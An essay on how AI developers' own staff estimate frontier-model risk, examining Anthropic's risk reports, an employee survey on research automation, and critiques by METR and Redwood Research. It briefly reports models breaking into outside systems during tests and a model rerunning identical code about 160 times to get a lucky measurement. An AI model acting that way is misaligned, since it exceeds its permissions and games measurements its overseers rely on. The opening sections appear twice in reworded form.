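# How AI Developers' Own Staff Estimate the Risk of Their Models, and What Could Make the Estimates Credible

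## Who estimates the risk of a frontier model, and why it is usually the developer

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence system at or near the limit of what any system can do at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, like Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Their models write software, answer hard questions in chemistry and biology, and carry out computer work that would take a specialist hours. The same abilities could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network, and a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend could do damage on its own. So before a launch, somebody has to produce a risk estimate, which is a stated probability or level of serious harm. With few exceptions, employees of the company that wants to launch the model produce this estimate.

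### What a developer has to judge

Staff first assess what the model can do when a determined user pushes it, for example to plan a cyberattack. They also judge how well the safeguards work: the training that makes the model refuse, the filters that block dangerous answers, the checks on who may open an account, and the monitoring that catches misuse afterwards. From this they estimate how often harm would get through, given how many people would try and what would follow if one succeeded. They continue this work after launch, because users find new ways around filters and unforeseen incidents occur.

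According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company assesses its models and safeguards during research, when its own staff begin to use a model, and when customers do. A model needs a safety review to advance. The determinations can go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which a committee of the board oversees. Assessment at the stage of internal use matters because some models never leave the company, so customers, academics and journalists cannot test them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic assessed a model it calls Model 2, which it does not plan to release.

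The large developers have written down in advance which abilities should trigger which precautions. These policies are called safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a fuller argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

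The company that measures the model also writes the threshold and can change it. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people seeking them, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant help but says they fall short of the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises the company's openness overall and accepts the new wording as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon.

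### Where the judgements appear, and who writes them

A system card is released with a model and reports the tests and the company's conclusions. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), for example, staff treated the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. They also kept to the company's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions) is low.

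A risk report is a longer argument that the danger is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and considers its safeguards as well as the models' abilities. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the report aims to estimate both how much risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The two estimates can differ widely, since a company may add little to a large danger.

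*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concerned the model Claude Opus 4, lists four Anthropic employees as writers of the main report and two more, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, as internal reviewers. Many other employees contribute through interviews and surveys. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report externally.

### Informed and interested

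The argument for having employees make the estimate is that they know things nobody else does. They have the model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that determine its behaviour), the training records, the incident logs, and months of daily work with the model. Some of what they know isn't written down. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Samuel Bowman, the pilot report's lead author, said the work took about six months. Most of that time went into asking hundreds of colleagues who would notice if the model did some particular odd thing, whom they would tell, and whether anyone would get an alert. These conversations uncovered a file-permissions problem that no one had been tracking and that an outsider would probably not have known to ask about. Two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe turned out to depend on it.

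Bowman also said his team avoided the term "safety case", which other industries use for a rigorous argument that a system is safe, because those industries can draw on decades of failure statistics that AI developers don't have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly treats such cases as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Nuclear operators also build their own risk models, and a regulator reviews them. Without failure statistics, estimates of AI risk depend more on judgement, and the people with the most experience of a model work for its developer.

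Outsiders who want to check a developer's risk estimate depend on the developer for information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning text those models produce before they answer, and unpublished facts about how each company monitors them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with part of Anthropic's February report, also drew on material from an earlier review: passages that Anthropic had removed from a public version, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Greg Casar, a US congressman, had less access. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, his office asked which models, dates and kinds of test lay behind the 141,006 test runs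 the company had reviewed, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Outsiders could not find this out for themselves. Some outsiders are starting to get more direct access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that assessors from four outside organisations would work on site.

However, employees gain if they judge a model safe enough to launch. A launch brings in revenue, many of them hold shares in the company, and their careers are tied to it. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has warned investors that incidents involving its models could damage its reputation, business and finances, as NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reported. A published finding of high risk could do the same. The employees' interest is not only financial.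 In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passes a cost-benefit test for society because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Employees who believe this have an unselfish reason to want a launch to go ahead, and they may find that motive harder to notice than a selfish one.

I don't think the experts' knowledge or their stake in the outcome is enough, on its own, to settle whether to trust them, and the reasons are different for each.

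## Who estimates the risk of a frontier model, and why it is usually the developer

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence system that is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the best known. Their models write software, answer hard questions in chemistry and biology, and do computer work that would take a specialist hours. The same abilities could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network, and a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend could do damage on its own. Before a launch, somebody therefore has to produce a risk estimate, which is a stated probability or level of serious harm, and with few exceptions that person works for the developer.

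### What a developer has to judge

Staff first assess what the model can do when a determined user pushes it, for example to help plan a cyberattack. They also have to judge how well the safeguards work, which are the training that makes the model refuse, the filters that block dangerous answers, the checks on who may open an account, and the monitoring that catches misuse afterwards. From these judgments, they estimate how often harm would get through, given how many people would try and what would follow if one succeeded. The work continues after launch because users find new ways around filters and unexpected incidents occur.

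According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company assesses its models and safeguards during research, when its own staff begin to use a model, and again when customers do. A model needs a safety review to advance. These assessments can go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which a committee of the board oversees. The assessment at internal use matters because some models are never released, so customers, academics and journalists cannot test them. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic assessed Model 2, which it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

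The large developers have safety frameworks, written policies that set out in advance which abilities should trigger which precautions. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a fuller argument. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

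The company that measures a model's risk also sets the threshold and can change it. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people seeking them. It now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic grants that its models may give such people significant help, but holds that they fall short of the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi generally praises the company's openness and accepts the new wording as a reasonable main scenario, but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon.

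### Where the judgements appear, and who writes them

A system card comes out with a model and reports the tests and the company's conclusions. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, for example, staff treated the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. They also kept to the company's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions) is low.

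A risk report is a longer argument that the risk is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and considers its safeguards as well as the models' abilities. The company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the report sets out to estimate how much risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The two estimates can differ widely, since a company may add little to a large risk.

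*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on Claude Opus 4, lists four Anthropic employees as writers of the main report and two more, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, as its internal reviewers. Many other employees contribute through interviews and surveys. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an external review.

### Informed and interested

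The argument for leaving the estimate to employees is that they know things nobody else does. They have the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), the training records, the incident logs, and months of daily experience with the model. Some of what matters exists only in people's heads. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described how his team took about six months to put together the pilot report. They spent most of that time asking hundreds of colleagues what would happen if the model did some particular odd thing, including who would see it, whom they would tell, and whether anybody would get an alert. The interviews revealed a file-permissions problem that no one had been tracking and that an outsider would hardly have known to ask about. Two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe turned out to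 depend on it.

Bowman also explained why his team avoided the term "safety case", which other industries use for a rigorous argument that a system is safe. Those industries can draw on decades of failure statistics that AI developers lack. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) likewise treats such cases as an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Without those statistics, risk estimates depend more on judgement, and the people with the most experience of the system work for the developer. Nuclear operators also build their own risk models, but a regulator reviews them.

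Outsiders who want to check a developer's estimate depend on the developer for information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning text those models produce before they answer, and unpublished information about how each company monitors the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February report, also drew on material from an earlier review: passages Anthropic had removed from a public version, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

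US congressman Greg Casar depended on the developer in the same way, but from a weaker position. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, his office asked which models, dates and kinds of test lay behind the 141,006 runs the company had reviewed, and whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Nobody outside the company could work that out. This dependence has begun to ease. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI announced that assessors from four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company.

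However, employees gain if the answer comes out as "safe enough". A launch brings in revenue, many of them hold shares in the company, and their careers depend on it. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has warned investors that incidents involving its models could damage its reputation, business and finances, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. A published finding of high risk could damage them too. Anthropic also concluded in its February risk report that its work to date passes a cost-benefit test for society, arguing that the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Employees who believe this have an unselfish reason to want a launch to go ahead, which they may find harder to notice than a selfish one.

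Employees who estimate the risk of their company's model have both expert knowledge and an interest in the result. Evidence about a new model nearly always supports a range of defensible estimates, and the employees' interest influences which one they choose. Private evidence may make a biased choice easier, since no one outside can see which results they passed over. But if the public rejects their estimate, the logs remain inside the company, and whoever replaces the employees has to guess what the logs contain.

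Both considerations are weaker than they first look. Anthropic held the records of its models' break-ins but, as thezvi points out, did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Interested parties also publish things that embarrass them. The public knows about the 133 million contractor chats that ran without biological-weapons filters because Anthropic disclosed them.

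### Conflict of interest, bias and lying

Arguments about developers' risk estimates often conflate three accusations: conflict of interest, bias and lying. An engineer who owns shares in her employer has a conflict of interest, even if all her estimates are perfect. Her estimates are biased if they are systematically higher or lower than the evidence supports. She is lying if she gives an estimate she doesn't believe.

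Any of these can occur without the others. A safety researcher who owns shares may overcompensate and overstate the risk. A critic with no money at stake may have a biased view because he has seen only the incidents that reached the press. A group whose members all say what they think can still produce an estimate that is too low if the colleagues who thought the risk was high have already resigned.

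Conflicts of interest, lies and biased forecasts also require different evidence. An employment contract is enough to show a conflict. Showing that someone lied requires evidence of what they privately thought. Showing that forecasts are biased ideally requires a long run of estimates to compare with outcomes, and there have been no AI catastrophes to compare them with. That is why critics often infer bias from the conflict of interest, which they can observe. The inference has some force, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

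### One input, a fivefold difference

An invented example shows how much room there is. Suppose that ten people a year try to use a model for some serious harm. Each has a 0.3 chance of passing the account checks. For those who pass, there is a probability *p* that the model's safeguards fail, and if they fail there is a 0.2 chance that harm follows. The expected number of harmful events a year is

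10 × 0.3 × *p* × 0.2 = 0.6*p*.

If staff put *p* at 0.05, the result is 0.03 events a year, or about one every 33 years. At 0.01, it is 0.006 events a year, or about one every 167 years. Changing *p* alone, which only the developer's staff are in a position to estimate, changes the result by a factor of five.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers attack the safeguards 200 times and extract a complete set of dangerous instructions twice. The failure rate is 0.01. If eight other attempts produced partial instructions and the testers count those as failures too, the rate is 0.05. Honest people could arrive at either figure because there are arguments for both ways of counting, but pressure to meet a launch date may make one seem more convincing.

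The distortion can also be spread across all four inputs. Dividing each by 1.5 would be hard to object to in any single case, but together the changes again lower the result about fivefold. On the other hand, an outsider who has seen none of the test results might be able to say only that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.5, which would put the answer anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.3, a 500-fold range. In this example, the insider's possible bias reduces accuracy less than the outsider's ignorance does.

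### Words in place of numbers

Readers of real risk reports cannot run this calculation, because the reports give both their conclusions and their inputs in words. The conclusions in Anthropic's February report ranged from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described breaking their cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That phrase describes something very like *p*, and it fits 0.05, 0.01 and 0.0001 about equally well.

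Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides the risk from misalignment into separate kinds. For each kind, it considers the probability that the harmful event happens, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. It describes these terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi calls the breakdown an accounting identity, which is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the terms.

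No frontier developer appears to have published, in 2026, a numerical probability of catastrophic harm from a particular model. A footnote in the February report mentions a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but only to explain what Anthropic would count as a very large increase. Executives give figures for AI in general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), but customers and regulators can't learn the risk of a particular model from that figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has himself offered 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

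Anthropic (2025) explained in its pilot report that it described the risk in words because staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. That justifies not publishing one precise figure, but it is a weaker reason for publishing no figures at all, since a range or the spread of individual staff estimates would at least have shown how much staff disagreed.

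The drawback of rating risk in words is easiest to see over time. The pilot report put the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 at "very low" but not negligible. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk with a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the estimated risk had risen by an unstated amount within the same label. In August the label changed to "low". Anthropic's September system card attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Readers cannot tell from the word alone whether staff thought the most likely value had gone up, or only the worst value they could not rule out.

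## How staff opinions become a published risk conclusion

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development as "very low". Most of the support for that rating came from a questionnaire that 16 employees filled in. Outsiders can rarely trace a developer's rating back this far, but they can here because Anthropic published a breakdown of the answers in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card and METR later obtained the questions.

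A model that could do AI research might speed up work on its successor, which would speed up work on the next one, until a company's methods for assessing and reducing risk could no longer keep pace. Because of this risk, Anthropic set its capability threshold at a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company has since redefined the threshold, but staff judged Opus 4.6 against this version.

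### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic had built automated tests of research skill, which could rule out that a model was able to do an entry-level researcher's job but could not confirm that it was. The tests have clear scores and end within hours, while a researcher gets vague instructions and works on projects that last for weeks.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, the model has to make low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, well above the pass mark of four times. It scored 0.61 on a set of scaled-down projects like those of Anthropic's own researchers.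 A score below 0.6 would have made the company confident that the model fell short. Its failures included a test that required writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the harder checks and needed 90%.

Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer gave useful evidence and that it would probably stop running them. It also took the score's jump from 190 to 427 as a sign that tooling was limiting the score more than the model was. So the company turned to people who worked with the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi responded with "Yikes". He agreed with the release decision and thought other developers' systems were worse, but he believed the formal tests were no longer very informative and Anthropic was now relying on "vibes".

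### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. This time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, reasoning that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

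Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five directly, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. For example, some had said the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with a person helping. Afterward, the company reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

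The team that ran the evaluations wrote them up, a separate internal team criticised the write-up, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to apply the safety framework, made the decision with the chief executive. Nobody had decided beforehand what survey result would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic said only that it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its internal domains if a model had crossed the threshold.

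Anthropic simplified the result when restating it. The system card's section on the survey gives the split of eleven, three and two and describes the follow-up, but the summary before it gives only "0 of 16". In the February risk report, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and left out the five initial answers.

The company also expressed less doubt in the risk report than in the card. In the card, it called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model and placed itself in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin. In the risk report's summary table, it described the model as "far from" able to fully automate research. That phrase refers to a higher bar, the automation of everything that research in a whole field requires, and the company acknowledged later in the report that the entry-level bar had become harder to rule out.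 But somebody who read only the summary would not learn that nearly a third of the respondents had first answered differently. thezvi has a similar complaint about the August 2026 risk report. He argues that the company several times concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

Anthropic had little to gain under its own rules from a reassuring result. Crossing the threshold would have required strong protection against theft of the model's weights, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that the company had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such an argument for every more capable one, so that it would not have to depend on judgements as subjective as this. A wish to avoid extra work therefore doesn't easily explain the drift towards reassurance,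 which ordinary summarising is enough to produce.

### METR's review of the survey

METR examined this part of the risk report between March and May 2026, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. It posted two versions of its findings and recommends reading the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

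METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies the answer options as the survey's main problem. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If, hypothetically, all 16 respondents thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace an L4 within three months, the survey would record that nobody believed it could. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

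A 30% chance of crossing the threshold would mean a lower chance of catastrophe, because a lot would still have to go wrong afterwards. But Anthropic's argument that the risk was "very low" rested on the model lacking the ability, and didn't address what would follow if the model had it.

METR also raised a minor issue with the survey's wording. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being the stricter level of safeguards associated with the threshold, and its opening told respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. METR considered it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the title and opening could make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the threshold out. The heading of the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which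 METR thought might lead employees to understate the model's abilities.

It also classed the follow-up as minor, although the follow-up reduced the number of dissenting answers from five to zero. METR was concerned that employees may feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges.

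The follow-up could distort the result even without any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think the threshold is met and twelve don't. One of the four misreads the question and answers "unlikely", while two of the twelve misread it the other way, so the form shows five people saying yes. If the company checks only those five, it corrects two mistakes and gets three. If it checks everybody, it gets the correct count of four. Checking only surprising answers removes real errors in this example, but only the ones that raised the count.

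METR learned in correspondence that one of Anthropic's five respondents had not changed their answer and had never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic explained that the respondent "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but the company had counted the missing answer as a no. METR said an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and that fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue.

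METR also found gaps in the reasoning that led from the survey to the rating. Anthropic had assumed that if a model could not automate AI research, it could not automate research in any other field, such as weapons, either. METR thought this was probably right but said it needed an argument. It also pointed out that a model doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous. If models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while humans only chose the direction, AI progress could speed up enormously.

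METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. The additional information Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped, but METR also needed evidence from its own tests of the model and from months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

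I think this is the most important finding in the review because of when the evidence became available. Anthropic's conclusion was right as far as anyone can tell, but METR agreed partly because of months of uneventful public use, which had not yet happened when Anthropic reached its conclusion and launched the model in February. For a model that the public never gets to use, that kind of evidence may never become available.

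### How much 16 answers can support

It's worth working out what the survey could show even if none of METR's objections applied. Suppose that the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, and accept the final count of zero. If a share *q* of all staff believe that the model meets the threshold, the chance that a sample of 16 contains none of them is (1 − *q*)^16. That chance drops to 5% when

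*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

At the usual 95% level, zero out of 16 is compatible with as many as 17% of staff holding the contrary view. Counting the respondent who never answered directly as a yes gives one out of 16 and raises the upper limit to about 26%.

Before the follow-up, five of the 16 respondents (31%) thought the model was within three months of replacing an entry-level colleague. The 95% interval for all of Anthropic's technical staff runs from about 11% to 59%, so the first answers alone couldn't rule out that most of them thought so.

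The true uncertainty is larger than these figures because the sample wasn't random, and colleagues who use the same tools and read the same internal messages don't form their opinions independently. More importantly, these calculations estimate how many employees hold a belief, not whether it is correct. A much bigger survey would narrow the interval around staff opinion but wouldn't solve this second problem.

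### Whether people know how much AI helps them

METR had a particular reason to doubt that employees can judge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial it published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen subset. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

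Those programmers used the tools of early 2025, so their slowdown is weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 affects an engineer at Anthropic. The size of their mistake is still relevant, because they were skilled and had just done the work, yet they thought the tools had sped them up.

They also erred in AI's favour. If Anthropic's staff do the same, they overrate the model, and the survey overstates the risk. METR's other criticisms mostly suggest that the survey understated it. But METR was especially sceptical of answers to a harder question, which was how much more a model could do with better tools when respondents hadn't used it for long. A person can overestimate the help she gets today and still underestimate what the model could do in three months with a scaffold nobody has built yet. The experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's best speedup shows how easily that could happen.

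Anthropic's survey may have the same problem. Respondents' estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some jobs benefit more than others, but a range this wide suggests that respondents were not all measuring the same thing.

### The next model

In April 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. By then, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Mythos Preview beat the human benchmark on nearly all the old automated tests, but Anthropic reported those scores only for comparison.

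Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. The company wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before, but it held no such dialogue. Publishing the raw answers was an improvement, though it was less useful to suggest, without checking, that they were too high.

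The answers changed surprisingly little. Five of 18 is 28%, compared with the 31% who initially gave such answers about Opus 4.6, yet Anthropic described the new model as a "striking leap" over the old one. The samples are too small to support a firm comparison, and the two groups may have included different people. Staff may also judge a new model against whatever the previous one could not do, so that their standard for an "entry-level researcher" rises as models improve. Either way, a survey whose results barely change when models improve that much isn't much use for detecting a threshold.

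Anthropic itself put less weight on the survey than it had in February. Its main reason for its conclusion was that staff had used the model heavily in their daily work and the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The company called this a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of how research was going, and conceded that the basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible to others. The conclusion still rested on staff opinion, but one official had gathered it informally, which makes it harder for outsiders to criticise. METR could find the missing "<1%" option in the survey because it had a questionnaire to examine, which a series of conversations does not provide.

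To make the judgement more concrete, Anthropic described failures that it thought an employee of that grade would avoid. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which the user caught four factual errors, even after asking it to check its work. In another, a user asked whether a piece of Anthropic's software accepts two messages in a row from the same side. The model answered yes, then no with equal confidence, and found out that its first answer was right only when the user told it to run a quick test. In a third, after it had finished making some code faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

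These look like things a competent researcher would avoid, but staff picked them from internal reports of problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Outside evidence was more favourable to the model. One external partner gave it an unpublished research problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find the four, but noted that the task was unusually easy to check and so perhaps easy to automate.

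### The trend that bent upwards

Anthropic also introduced a statistical measure of whether AI progress is speeding up. It combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single ability score for each model and tracks whether the scores are rising faster than before. If general progress has not accelerated, AI cannot have accelerated it. The measure has an advantage over a survey because it does not depend on people's impressions of their own work.

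But progress had accelerated. Depending on where Anthropic split the timeline, its models' recent scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier ones. The uncertainty was large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model like Mythos Preview accurately. The threshold concerned only acceleration caused by AI, so Anthropic turned to its staff again to explain why this acceleration didn't meet it.

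Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details were sensitive. It gave some outside reviewers more information. The weakness of this evidence is that it relies on people's judgments of how much AI contributed to their own work, and METR's programmers got a similar question wrong.

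Anthropic had also looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledged that examining only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. Nobody looked for contributions that staff had failed to credit to the model, so the check was one-sided, like the one in the February survey.

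It also argued that the bend reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI caused an acceleration, Mythos Preview itself would not be implicated. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that this is backward, because if weaker models already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one. That seems right to me, although Redwood Research treats it as a side issue and is mainly concerned with a number.

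### A fourfold gain

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The average was about fourfold, calculated as a geometric mean to limit the effect of a few very large answers. The company wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched its own experience. It then argued that the overall pace of AI progress had less than doubled, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Doubling the pace through staff productivity alone, it said, would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

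Redwood Research objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what "fourfold" means. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be as well off if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration. If "fourfold" meant this, the Redwood Research author would be alarmed, and would shorten their median forecast for a milestone called Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3.

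Redwood Research works out what such a gain would do to AI progress as follows. Let *s* be the factor by which staff speed up and *c* the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. Progress in algorithms then speeds up by about

*s*^0.55 × *c*^0.45.

With *s* = 4 and *c* unchanged at 1, this is about 2.15. On this view, algorithms account for roughly two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. Doubling the overall pace would require an *s* of about 5.3.

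Anthropic's "ten times larger" implies an *s* near 40. Redwood Research's formula gives 4.7 times the normal pace of progress even at an *s* of 30, which is around the limit of where Redwood Research trusts it. So either Anthropic's fourfold figure doesn't measure serial labour acceleration, or the company uses a very different model of research progress, which Redwood Research thinks it should publish or show to outside reviewers.

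The formula is also uncertain. Redwood Research considers exponents of 0.7 or 0.3 for staff speed somewhat plausible. With those exponents, the same calculation turns a literal fourfold gain into an overall pace of about 2.1 or 1.3 times normal. Anthropic's example of dramatic acceleration is a doubling, so whether the literal figure reaches that level depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

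Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that the true acceleration is about 1.55, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. It offers no data for this. If Redwood is right, the same formula gives a pace only about 1.2 times normal, and Anthropic's conclusion holds even though its argument is unclear.

Staff could honestly report a fourfold gain even if AI added much less than that to the company's research. For example, an engineer might use the model to draw five charts in an hour, when drawing them herself would have taken an eight-hour day. She could truthfully call that an eightfold gain, but without AI she would have drawn only one of the charts, because the others weren't worth the trouble. Anthropic did not publish the wording of its question, so readers can't tell whether staff estimated how much longer their recent work would have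 taken without AI or how much AI adds to the company's research.

### Whom to ask

METR and Redwood Research both want better surveys, but they disagree about who should answer them. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Redwood Research cares less about an unbiased sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what each notion of productivity means and have thought about it. Ideally, it would have a third party carry out the survey or interviews.

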